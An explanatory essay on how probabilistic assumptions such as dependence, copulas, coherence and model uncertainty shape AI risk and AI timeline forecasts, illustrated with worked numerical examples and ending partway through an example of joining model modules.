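# Specifying and checking the probabilistic assumptions in models of AI risk and AI progress

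## What a probabilistic assumption is in a model of AI

A model of AI risk or AI progress uses equations to turn a list of inputs into a forecast, such as the year AI systems will be able to do a certain job or the damage criminals will do with the help of AI. A probabilistic assumption is any choice in such a model that fixes a probability, a distribution, a dependence between quantities, or the equations that link them. Insurers can base many of these choices on long records of past losses, but in AI forecasting someone mostly has to pick the numbers, because the events of interest have happened rarely or never.

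The models fall into two broad families. A timeline model outputs a date, or a spread of dates, for some capability. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has built one for a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. He thinks the milestone is as likely to come before his median date as after it. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that the original version of the model used measurements of time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%.

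A risk model outputs a probability of harm or an expected amount of it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies three terms: how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events, the probability that the sequence runs to its end, and the size of the harm if it does. Suppose attackers make eight attempts a year, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.125, and each success costs $2 million. The expected damage is 8 × 0.125 × $2 million, or $2 million a year. The probability of at least one success in the year is a separate output, about 0.66 if the attempts are independent.

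### Degrees of belief

For a question like "will AI systems do nearly all AI research by 2032?", a probability states how strongly someone believes the answer is yes, given what they know. People often learn probability as a frequency, such as a fair coin landing heads in about half of many tosses, but this question has one answer and no long run of repetitions. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, recommend the Bayesian reading, in which a probability is a degree of belief, for AI because it lets a modeller start from an expert's judgement and revise it as test results or incidents come in.

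The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in its guidance NUREG-1855 (2017), makes a related distinction between aleatory uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the events themselves and which study cannot remove, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Most of the uncertainty in models of AI is epistemic, so two well-informed people can give different probabilities for the same event without either making an arithmetic mistake.

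The running example from here on is an invented model in which harm requires three steps. The AI system must be capable enough to plan an attack, the attacker must get past the developer's safeguards, and the target's defences must fail. The modeller gives each step a probability of 0.5.

Each of those halves is a marginal probability, the probability of one event taken alone, whatever happens to the others. A conditional probability is the probability of one event given another: for instance, the probability that the defences fail given that the system is capable enough to plan the attack. The joint distribution gives a probability to every combination of outcomes. With three steps that can each succeed or fail there are eight combinations, and harm is the one in which all three succeed. Its probability always obeys this rule, where the bar means "given":

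P(1 and 2 and 3) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2)

If the steps are independent, learning the result of one doesn't change the probabilities of the others. The conditional probabilities then equal the marginal ones, and the answer is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. The modeller has made four choices to get this answer: a probability of 0.5 for each of the three steps, and independence. The next section covers what happens without independence.

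Published models have much the same structure. Touzet and colleagues quote a formula from Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues that multiplies the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it given that it exists, and the probability that harm occurs given the misuse. Because the later terms are conditional, the product is right whether or not the steps are independent. But the person who estimates those terms has to imagine a world in which the earlier steps have already happened and judge how likely the next step is in that world. If they give a marginal probability instead, the answer may be wrong even though the formula looks the same.

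### Where the numbers come from

Elicitation is a procedure for turning an expert's knowledge into stated probabilities or distributions. It can be elaborate, with several rounds of estimates and discussion between them, or very light. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a light example, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). In it, Thomas Kwa describes his parameter values as "basically educated guesses", which he drew from other timeline models and from asking around. The whole exercise took him about 15 hours. His openness about this is useful because readers could not tell from the finished graph alone whether the values were guessed or measured.

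Experts often find a big question easier to answer in pieces. Decomposition means splitting a question into parts, judging each part, and calculating the answer from those judgments, as in the three-step model. Murray and colleagues give arguments for and against it. An expert answering a narrow question has fewer things to keep in mind, and the finished model shows which step does most to limit the harm. But an expert answering the broad question can draw on a general sense of how often such attacks succeed, including by routes that nobody wrote down, which a list of steps leaves out. Experts who judge separate parts may also each picture a different attack, and the product of their answers may then not describe any possible attack. Splitting a question more finely is therefore itself an assumption, and it can make the answer less accurate.

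A modeller who is unsure of a probability can state a range for it. Monte Carlo simulation then draws many random values from the input ranges to produce a range of results. In the three-step example, the modeller might replace each 0.5 with a range from 0.3 to 0.7 in which every value is equally likely. A computer draws one value for each step, multiplies the three, stores the result and repeats this thousands of times. The results can lie anywhere between 0.027 and 0.343, and if the draws are independent, their average settles at 0.125. Touzet and colleagues list the technique among ways to cope with scarce data, though they warn about poor inputs. This somewhat overstates what the technique can do. More draws make the calculation more exact but add no knowledge about attackers or safeguards, so a smooth curve from a million draws can still depend on three ranges that one person guessed.

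### Structure, parameters, dependence and scope

The structure of a model is the set of quantities in it and the form of the equations between them. In the invented model, the rule that harm needs all three steps is part of the structure. In models of AI progress, the shape of growth is also structural. Kwa reports that changing one setting in the AI Futures Model, the one that controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

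Parameters are the numbers or ranges that go into the equations. Kwa's own model, for instance, assumes that AI had automated between 25% and 50% of AI research and development tasks in January 2026.

Whether an assumption is part of a model's structure or one of its parameters depends on how the modeller writes the model down. The AI Futures Model has a parameter for faster-than-exponential growth, so a user can vary it and see how the predicted date changes. Kwa deliberately excluded such growth from his equations to be conservative. Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs or structure to see how much its output changes, and people usually change only the inputs. Kwa did this and found that the two parameters that mattered most were how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how readily capability gains turn into automated work. Varying his parameters can't show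 how much the excluded growth matters, because his model has no input for it.

Dependence is the degree to which learning one quantity changes the probabilities of another. It can exist between events in a model, such as safeguards failing and defences failing, or between the modeller's uncertain inputs, since a person who has set one input too low may be likely to have set another too low as well. Murray and colleagues leave out any link between the number of attackers and the probability that an attack succeeds, although they expect more people to try when success is likelier. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that the number of possible links grows quickly, from ten pairs among five parameters to forty-five among ten. By the same count, Kwa's model, with 8 parameters, has 28 pairs, and the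 AI Futures Model, which Kwa counts at 33 parameters, has 528, too many correlations to elicit from experts. Jackson and colleagues find that most current risk models assume that the parameters are independent, and they think the assumption is rarely justified.

Scope covers what the modeller left out. Kwa's model, for example, has no feedback from the wider economy to AI progress. Omissions tend to make a risk model's total too low, because the total excludes harm from any missing route. Participants in the workshop suggested that many current methods may therefore yield only lower bounds. Statisticians can allow for missing routes with a "leak" term, which is a small probability that the outcome arrives by some route not in the model. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the need for one but set it to zero for simplicity. A better number would be hard to estimate, because it would have to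 account for routes the modellers hadn't thought of. In a timeline model, the direction of the error is less clear. Leaving out feedback from economic growth could make the forecast date too late, while leaving out a shortage of chips or electricity could make it too early.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long used a similar division of epistemic uncertainty into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty, which correspond closely to parameters, structure and scope. It includes dependence in parameter uncertainty, as a correlation between what analysts know about different inputs. For AI, there is good reason to make dependence a separate category. A modeller has to write down some structure and parameters but can assume independence without writing anything, so a reviewer who checks the listed inputs one by one will miss that assumption.

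### Coherence, evidence and outcomes

People who ask whether a model's probabilities are "right" may have different checks in mind. The easiest is coherence, which means that the stated probabilities obey the rules of probability. Harm in the three-step model requires every step to succeed, so it can't be more probable than any one of them. A modeller who gives 0.5 to each step and 0.6 to harm is therefore incoherent, and a reviewer can see this without knowing anything about AI. But coherence is a weak test, because very different estimates can pass it. If the steps are independent, giving each a probability of 0.1 yields 0.001 for harm, and giving each 0.5 yields 0.125. Both sets of probabilities are coherent, although their estimates of harm differ by a factor of 125.

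Choosing between them requires evidence for the separate numbers, which exists or could be gathered. Kwa proposes estimating how much of AI research is already automated from randomised trials of uplift (the increase in a person's success, speed or output that comes from using AI), records of how people use coding agents, and surveys of laboratory staff. Jackson and colleagues suggest a similar check for single steps of a risk model, in which novice hackers attempt a challenge with an AI system and their improvement is compared with the figure in the model. They also want modellers to log every assumption with its evidence and their confidence in it, so that they can tell which entries are out of date when a stronger AI system or a new kind of attack appears. These methods don't settle the whole forecast, because a good trial supports one parameter in one setting, and applying a laboratory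 result to real criminals usually requires another judgement.

The remaining check is to wait and compare the forecasts with what happened. Forecasters are calibrated if their stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the things they called 70% likely happen. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

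Meteorologists had argued for more than half a century over how to grade forecasts before Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau published *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), which attributed much of the trouble to the lack of an agreed scale of goodness. The Brier score, in its common form for yes-or-no events, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and scores for many forecasts are usually averaged. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.7 probability that an AI system will pass a certain test by December. The score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the system passes and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it fails. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 every time.

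Because the error is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 0.7 and states it expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If the same forecaster stated 0.9 to look bold, the expected score would be 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse.

All this works well when there are many forecasts that come due soon, as with the weather, but badly for a single estimate of a rare harm. If one model puts the yearly probability of a disaster at 0.125 and another puts it at 0.01, a year without a disaster has a probability of 0.875 under the first and 0.99 under the second. Such a year favours the lower estimate by only 1.13 to 1. It would take about 25 such years to reach odds of 20 to 1, and by then neither model would describe the AI systems in use. Jackson and colleagues add that the outcomes that could validate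 a model of catastrophe are the ones people build the model to avoid. Models of more common harms are easier to test. Murray and colleagues note that if a model estimates a tenfold rise in annual damage and consistent loss figures show no change, its builders have good reason to recheck their parameters.

Modellers can at least check a timeline model's forecast when the predicted date arrives. Until then, they can try a backtest, running the model on past data to see whether it would have forecast what followed. Kwa wanted to backtest his model on data from before 2026 but concluded that this was probably not feasible, because the model is mainly about the automation of AI research, and there was very little of that before 2025.

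## Why probabilities for the parts do not settle the whole

The invented three-step model assigns each step a probability of 0.5 and assumes the steps are independent, so its probability of harm is 0.125. Someone could accept all three step probabilities and still reject that result, because many joint distributions have the same marginal probabilities.

The marginal probabilities leave much of the joint distribution open. The eight probabilities in the joint distribution of the three steps must add up to 1, so a modeller can choose seven and the last one follows. With ten yes/no quantities there are 1,024 combinations and 1,023 free numbers. Specifying the ten marginal probabilities leaves 1,013 of these open, and adding a probability for each of the 45 pairs still leaves 968. If the modeller instead assumes that all ten quantities are independent, the ten marginals determine all the other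 numbers.

Experts can disagree about these missing numbers, as they do about marginals. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017), a review of ways to elicit dependence, treats independence as a property of one person's beliefs. A colleague who knows more about how attacks work may therefore see a link that the modeller does not.

### How far the answer can move

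If harm occurs exactly when all three steps succeed, and each step has a marginal probability of 0.5, the probability of harm can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. It can't exceed the probability of the least likely step, and it reaches 0.5 if the steps always succeed or fail together.

For the lower limit, consider how the attack can fail. The probability that at least one step fails can't exceed the sum of the separate failure probabilities, which is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5. The probability that all succeed is therefore at least 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Since no probability is negative, this tells us only that the answer is at least 0. It really is 0 if, for example, the attacker gets past the safeguards only when the AI system is too weak to plan the attack. For any three steps with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the same reasoning gives the Fréchet bounds, which bear the name of the mathematician Maurice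 Fréchet:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2) ≤ P(1 and 2 and 3) ≤ min(p₁, p₂, p₃)

In relative terms, the bounds are much tighter for likely steps. If each of three steps has a probability of 0.9, the probability of all three must lie between 0.7 and 0.9, so the value under independence, 0.729, can't be far wrong. If each has a probability of 0.1, the bounds are 0 and 0.1, and the value under independence, 0.001, could be too low by a factor of 100. Chains of unlikely steps are common in models of catastrophe, and carelessly assuming independence can cause the largest relative errors in these chains.

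A modeller who knows nothing about the dependence can report the bounds. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) summarises methods for risk assessments in which such information is partial or missing. But a range of 0 to 0.5 is too vague for most decisions, so it usually helps to ask why the steps might be linked.

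### A shared cause

One likely reason is that the same strengths help an attacker at several steps. Jackson and colleagues give the example of an AI system that is good at creating malware and is probably also good at helping it evade detection. Suppose the modeller doesn't know whether the next AI system will be strong or weak at this kind of work and thinks each equally likely. With a strong system every step has a probability of 0.9, and with a weak one every step has a probability of 0.1. Each marginal is still 0.5, the average of 0.9 and 0.1. But the probability of harm is now:

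0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.5 × 0.729 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.365

This is almost three times the answer we get by assuming independence. The steps in this example are only conditionally independent, which means that once we know how strong the system is, we learn nothing more about one step from the results of the others. Before we know that, success at one step is evidence that the system is strong. After a first success, the probability of success at the second step rises from 0.5 to 0.82, and after two successes the probability for the third is about 0.89. An expert who answered 0.5 at every step would be failing to update on the earlier successes. Multiplying 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 gives 0.365 again, so the rule for conditional probabilities in the previous section gives the correct answer when the expert does update.

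Dependence can also lower the risk. If any one of the three events is enough to cause harm, independence gives a risk of 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. The shared cause lowers this to 0.635, because when one event does not occur, the others are less likely to occur. The table shows both cases for four joint distributions, all with marginals of 0.5.

| How the three events are linked | All three happen | At least one happens |
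|---|---|---|
| The second happens exactly when the first doesn't | 0 | 1 |
| Independent | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Shared cause, 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.365 | 0.635 |
| All happen or none does | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Adding a shared cause to the model also makes elicitation easier in some cases. Werner and colleagues describe this as an alternative to asking experts about dependence directly. The modeller adds quantities that are easier to judge, and the dependence follows from how they affect the others. In the example, two questions about strong and weak systems replace a set of questions about correlations. However, this method assumes that the steps are independent once the strength of the AI system is known. If attackers also differ in skill, that assumption is false, and the model will need a second shared cause.

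### Why checking pairs is not enough

A reviewer might hope to settle the matter by looking at every pair of steps. A standard example from probability theory shows why this can fail. Toss two fair coins and write 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Then define a third quantity, the exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one coin shows heads and 0 otherwise. There are four equally likely results:

| First coin | Second coin | Exclusive-or |
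|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each column contains two 1s, so each quantity has a marginal probability of 0.5. Any two columns both have a 1 in exactly one row, which gives a probability of 0.25, as independence requires. Testing every pair would therefore reveal no dependence. Yet no row has three 1s, so the probability that all three quantities are 1 is 0, not the 0.125 that full independence would give.

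If we define the third quantity as 1 when the coins match, the pairs are still independent, but the probability of three 1s is 0.25. Three marginals of 0.5 and independence within every pair therefore allow the probability of three 1s to be anything from 0 to 0.25. Pairwise information can narrow the range further. In the shared-cause example, each pair of steps succeeds together with probability 0.41, which confines the probability that all three succeed to between 0.32 and 0.41.

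Exact exclusive-or patterns are probably rare in attacks on computer systems, but milder three-way effects are easy to imagine. A company might ignore one unusual login or one strange download but shut down its network if it sees both. Whether the third step of an attack succeeds would then depend on the combination of the first two, which a table of pairwise correlations could not express.

### Copulas

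Many inputs to a model are ranges rather than yes/no steps. A modeller might have one distribution for the number of attacks in a year and another for the cost of each attack, but no joint distribution. A copula specifies how the two quantities depend on each other without changing either distribution.

In a Monte Carlo simulation, the computer draws a pair of percentiles, such as the 90th for the number of attacks and the 80th for their cost, using a rule (the copula) that makes high percentiles tend to occur together. It then looks up the value at each percentile in the separate distributions. Taken alone, each percentile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, so the separate distributions do not change. Werner and colleagues cite a 1959 result by the mathematician Abe Sklar, which guarantees that combining any set of separate distributions with any copula gives a proper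 joint distribution.

Because of that freedom, modellers have to choose a copula. They usually pick a family and then set its strength with a rank correlation, which measures how closely the order of one quantity's values follows the order of the other's. Rank correlation gives little information about extremes, as two copulas with the same rank correlation of 0.5 show. One is the Gaussian copula, which takes its dependence from the bell-shaped normal distribution. The other uses the same percentile for both quantities on half the draws and picks the percentiles independently on the rest.

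If the number of attacks is in its top 1%, the chance that the cost per attack is also in its top 1% is about 14% under the Gaussian copula and just over 50% under the other one. For the top 0.1%, the Gaussian figure falls to about 6%, while the other stays at about 50%. As the threshold moves further into the tail, this probability approaches a limit called the coefficient of upper tail dependence, which is 0 for the Gaussian copula and 0.5 for the other one.

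A modeller who picks the Gaussian copula because it is familiar assumes that the very worst values of two quantities hardly ever coincide, unless their correlation is perfect. This assumption may have little effect on estimates of average damage in a typical year, but it could greatly change the estimate for the worst year of a century. Data from ordinary years are little help in choosing a copula, and AI risk modellers have few extreme years to study.

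Experts could supply the missing information, though Werner and colleagues found limited experience with this, mostly in banking and insurance. They describe a method by Philipp Arbenz and Davide Canestraro that starts with a list of events that could make the first quantity extremely large. For each event, experts judge how likely it is to have occurred if the first quantity is extreme, and how likely it is to make the second quantity extreme too. The analyst multiplies the two answers for each event and adds up the products. This replaces a hard question about extremes with several questions about shared causes, but it still relies on the experts having thought of the important causes.

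### Coherence and what it costs to check

Some sets of stated probabilities are not consistent with any joint distribution. The previous section mentioned a modeller who gives 0.5 to each step and 0.6 to harm, and the Dutch book argument shows the problem with this using bets. Suppose the modeller treats a probability as the fair price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and will buy or sell at that price. An opponent sells the modeller a ticket on harm for $0.60 and buys one from the modeller on the first step for $0.50, which leaves the modeller $0.10 down. If harm occurs, the first step has succeeded too, so the two $1 payments cancel out. If the first step succeeds without harm, the modeller owes another $1. If the first step fails, neither ticket pays. The modeller loses at least $0.10 in every case.

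Bruno de Finetti proved that prices protect against such a guaranteed loss exactly when some joint distribution fits them all. The argument doesn't depend on anyone placing bets, which matters because betting may be a poor model of belief, since a person may refuse a bet for reasons unrelated to probability. If a modeller's probabilities fit no joint distribution, they describe no possible state of uncertainty, and any forecast calculated from them depends on which ones the calculation uses.

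Probabilities can be consistent for every pair of events and still be impossible together. Suppose three events each have a probability of 0.5, and each pair has a probability of 0.1 of happening together. Any two of these events are consistent on their own. The probability that at least one of the three happens is the sum of the individual probabilities, minus the sum of the pair probabilities, plus the probability that all three happen. That is at least 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, no joint distribution fits these numbers. A reviewer has to consider all three events together to find the mistake.

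*Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) sets out a general test for probabilities like these. A computer lists every combination of outcomes and treats the probability of each as an unknown. The unknowns can't be negative and must add up to 1. For each statement that has been given a probability, the unknowns for the combinations in which it is true must add up to that probability. If the system has a solution, the stated probabilities are coherent. The same system can be used to find the largest and smallest values that any other probability could take. For example, if three statements each have a probability of 0.5, the probability that all three are true can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5.

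Conditional probabilities need an extra check, because a solution might give the condition zero probability, and the equation would then hold whatever number the expert had stated. *Probabilistic entailment in the setting of coherence* (2013) gives a procedure that solves the system, finds the judgments whose conditions have zero probability in every solution, and repeats the test on those judgments alone until none remain.

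The problem is hard because the number of unknowns doubles with each new yes/no quantity. Computer scientists call the general problem probabilistic satisfiability, and *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) traces it to the logician George Boole. In 1988 George Georgakopoulos, Dimitris Kavvadias and Christos Papadimitriou showed that it is NP-complete. People can quickly check a proposed solution to a problem of this type, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly in large cases.

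Both halves of the proof are fairly simple. If a set of probability statements is coherent, some joint distribution fits them using only a small number of combinations of truth values, so a short list of those combinations and their probabilities is enough to show that the statements are coherent. If every stated probability is 1, checking coherence means checking whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once, which is NP-complete. A fast method for checking coherence would solve that problem too.

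Checking whether the probabilities in a model with ten yes/no quantities are coherent involves 1,024 unknowns, which an ordinary laptop can handle. Thirty quantities give more than a billion unknowns, too many to list easily, although cleverer methods can often exploit the structure of a particular problem. NP-completeness concerns the worst case as problems grow, so it is not a reason to leave a small model unchecked. A model that builds its joint distribution from conditional probabilities, as a Bayesian network does, is coherent from the start. The difficulty mainly affects people who collect many separately stated probabilities, such as forecasts on two hundred related questions about AI, and want to know whether those probabilities are coherent.

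### When the probabilities are themselves uncertain

A modeller may be unsure whether 0.5 is the right figure for a step. Suppose they think 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are equally likely to be right, independently for each of the three steps. The 27 possible combinations have products ranging from 0.001 to 0.729. The mean is still 0.125, because the mean of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their means. But the median is only 0.045, and 19 of the 27 products are below the mean. A single low value makes the product small even if the other two values are high.

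An entrant in a 2022 essay contest on AI risk used this effect to argue that most people overestimate the danger. The entrant asked 42 members of online communities interested in the subject for the probability of each of the six steps in a model where an AI system takes power away from humanity. A simulation then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers and repeated this 5,000 times. About half the results were below 3%, although the simple mean was about 9.6%. The entrant's main result was 1.6%, a geometric mean of the odds, which values near zero pull down strongly.

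The skew doesn't justify using the lower figure as the probability of catastrophe. If half of a large number of companies face a 0.1% risk of harm and the other half face a 72.9% risk, about 36.5% of them will come to harm, which is the simple mean. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of about 5%, and an insurer who based premiums on that figure would soon go bankrupt. The entrant had a better point about decisions. If the risk is either very low or very high, finding out which may be very valuable, since the best policy for the average may suit neither case.

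The simulation also assumed that a person's answers to different questions are unrelated. Critics of the essay objected that some people are more pessimistic overall than others, so combining answers from different people loses the connection between each person's answers. In the three-step example, if the same value, 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, applies to all three steps, the product is 0.001, 0.125 or 0.729, each equally likely. The median rises from 0.045 to 0.125 and the mean from 0.125 to 0.285. If the values match only half the time and are independent otherwise, the median is 0.081 and the mean 0.205.

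The survey data showed a similar effect. When the entrant multiplied each person's own six answers, the simple mean was about 17.3%, compared with 9.6% after mixing. The geometric mean of the odds rose only from 1.6% to 2.3%, so a large part of the skew remained. Missing answers make the comparison slightly imperfect, but it suggests that assuming independence had cut the mean risk by almost half.

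A chain of uncertain steps can also have a median above its mean. Suppose each step's probability has a 90% chance of being 0.95 and a 10% chance of being 0.05. With three independent steps, the median product is 0.857 and the mean is 0.636, so the median overstates the risk. Whether the median is above or below the mean depends on the ranges the modeller chose.

### The chance that the model is wrong

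Ranges and correlations describe uncertainty inside a model, but the model itself may be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculated risk is really a conditional probability: the chance of disaster given that the argument behind the calculation is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

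Suppose a model gives a one in a million risk of a disaster, but there is a 0.1% chance that the model has a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 1%. The case where the model is sound adds just under 1 in a million to the overall risk. The case where it is flawed adds 0.001 × 0.01, or 10 in a million. The overall risk is therefore about 11 in a million, and about 90% of it comes from the possibility that the model is flawed.

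A 0.1% chance of a serious flaw is probably too low for most models. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals apply, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They look for flaws in the theory, the model and the calculation. The theory can be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The model can leave something out. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers neglected a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The calculation can contain a mistake, which becomes more likely as the number of steps grows.

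A safety analysis for a particle collider shows how this last problem grows. The analysis used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing an error, far larger than the risk it calculated. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom later found a gap in the reasoning, after the collider had run for five years. Their corrected limit was lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean the danger is greater.

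One weakness of the formula is that someone has to guess the risk if the model is wrong, usually with very little evidence. In the example above, changing that guess from 1% to 10% raises the total from 11 to about 101 in a million, while a guess of one in a million gives a total of one in a million. Ord and colleagues accept that this term is hard to estimate, but reply that when the calculated risk is very small, almost any reasonable guess raises the total because it has little room to fall. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example, in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that figure as an overall probability, even if the physics behind it is excellent.

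For larger risks, the correction can raise or lower the estimate. Suppose the three-step model gives a 0.125 probability of harm, and its builder thinks there is a 30% chance that its structure is badly wrong. If the probability of harm in that case is 0.4, the overall figure is 0.7 × 0.125 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.21. If it is 0.02 instead, the overall figure is 0.09.

A second argument can reduce the chance of being misled, and Ord and colleagues recommend building one where the stakes are high. It helps most when its errors are independent of the first argument's. If two models each have a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and the flaws are independent, there is a 1% chance that both are flawed. If both models take their key inputs from the same survey, that chance could be as high as 10%, by the same upper bound that applies to the steps of an attack. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing several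 AI risk models and suggest that agreement between models built on different assumptions should increase confidence. The size of that increase should depend on how different the assumptions are.

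## Building a large model from smaller ones

Few people know enough to quantify every step between an AI system's abilities and the damage that criminals do with it. Compositional modelling, which means building a large model by joining smaller ones through quantities they explicitly share, lets experts divide the work. A security engineer can build a module about safeguards and an economist can build one about losses, and each only has to understand their own module and the quantities it shares with the others. When a developer releases a stronger AI system, the modellers can replace the capabilities module and keep most of the rest.

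Jackson and colleagues suggest that different groups could also reuse each other's modules, which would save effort and make their results easier to compare. They consider MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, a good starting point for cyberattacks. They know of no equivalent for biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control over AI systems.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of quantities and arrows, with a table of conditional probabilities for each quantity, that together define a joint distribution. An arrow runs from one quantity, the parent, to another whose probabilities depend on it directly, and the arrows can't form a loop. The joint distribution is the product of one term for each quantity:

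P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × P(x₂ | parents of x₂) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

A yes/no quantity needs one number if it has no parents, two if it has one yes/no parent, and four if it has two. Suppose a network has ten yes/no quantities with at most two parents each. Because the network has no loops, we can list the quantities so that parents come before their children. The first quantity then has no parents, the second at most one, and the other eight at most two. The network therefore needs at most 1 + 2 + 8 × 4 = 35 numbers, compared with 1,023 if the modeller assumes no structure.

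Leaving out arrows reduces the number of probabilities the modeller has to specify, but each missing arrow is an assumption of independence or conditional independence. In the shared-cause example of the previous section, arrows run from the strength of the AI system to each of the three steps, but none run between the steps. A reviewer can see in the diagram which arrows are missing and ask about them.

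Jackson and colleagues mention two practical limits. A quantity's table grows exponentially with the number of parents it has, so a network in which everything affects everything else saves nothing. The arrows also can't form loops, so a basic network can't show attackers and defenders responding to each other. A modeller can get around this by copying each quantity for each month, with arrows from one month to the next, but this adds many numbers to estimate.

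### Fault trees, event trees and noisy-OR

Safety engineers used simpler diagrams long before anyone modelled AI risk. Jackson and colleagues trace the first large-scale use of these diagrams to the Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975.

A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works backwards to its causes, which it connects with AND and OR gates. Suppose the unwanted event is that an attacker gets a dangerous answer from an AI system. This happens if the system complies with the request (probability 0.2) AND a separate filter misses the answer (0.1), OR if the attacker has stolen a copy with no safeguards (0.01). If all three are independent, the AND gate gives 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and the OR gate gives 1 − 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.03. But if the system complies with every request whose answer the filter would miss, the AND gate gives 0.1 and the total rises to about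 0.11.

An event tree works forwards from a starting event and branches at each success or failure. In the three-step model with independent steps, an attack stops at the first step with probability 0.5, at the second with probability 0.25 and at the third with probability 0.125, which leaves a probability of 0.125 that it causes harm. Engineers often use a fault tree to calculate the probability at each branch of an event tree. A Bayesian network can represent either kind of tree and can also include causes that affect several branches.

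The full probability table for a yes/no event with ten yes/no causes has 1,024 entries, one for each combination of causes. The noisy-OR shortcut replaces the table with 11 numbers, one for each cause plus a leak term for unlisted causes. Each cause's number is the probability that it is enough, when present, to produce the event. Suppose a stolen password lets an attacker in with probability 0.3, an unpatched server does so with probability 0.4, and the leak is 0.05. If both weaknesses are present, the attacker fails only if all three routes fail, so the probability of getting in is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.95, or about 0.6.

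Noisy-OR assumes that each cause works independently of the others and that adding a cause never makes the event less likely. It would fail for the company in the previous section that reacts only when it sees both an unusual login and a strange download. Neither sign has any effect alone, so noisy-OR would predict that the two together have none either.

### Probabilistic programs

A modeller can also write the model as a program whose variables are distributions. Squiggle, a small language from the non-profit Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, lets the modeller type "10 to 100" for a quantity they think has a 90% chance of being in that range. Analytica, a commercial package from Lumina Decision Systems, lets users draw a diagram of linked boxes and put a formula in each one. Both compute their results by Monte Carlo simulation.

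Programs are more flexible than trees or tables, but they make it easy to change the dependence between steps by accident. In the shared-cause example, a program that draws the strength of the AI system once and uses it for all three steps gives the correct answer of 0.365. If the program draws the strength again for each step, the steps become independent and the answer falls to 0.125. The two programs may differ by only a couple of lines, and every marginal probability is the same in both.

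### When two modules fit together

Suppose one module describes how an event A depends on a shared quantity S, and another describes how an event B depends on S. Someone who joins them calculates:

P(S, A, B) = P(S) × P(A | S) × P(B | S)

This is correct only if A and B are conditionally independent given S. The two teams must also mean the same thing by S, and they may not if they define it with a phrase like "a capable AI system".

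Two correct modules can give a wrong answer when they are joined. Suppose there is a 0.5 probability that attackers have a capable AI system, and attacks never work without one. One team finds that 18% of attackers with such a system get past the developer's safeguards. Another finds that the target's defences would fail against 18% of these attackers. Both figures are exactly right. Joining the modules gives a probability of harm of 0.5 × 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.0162 for each attacker.

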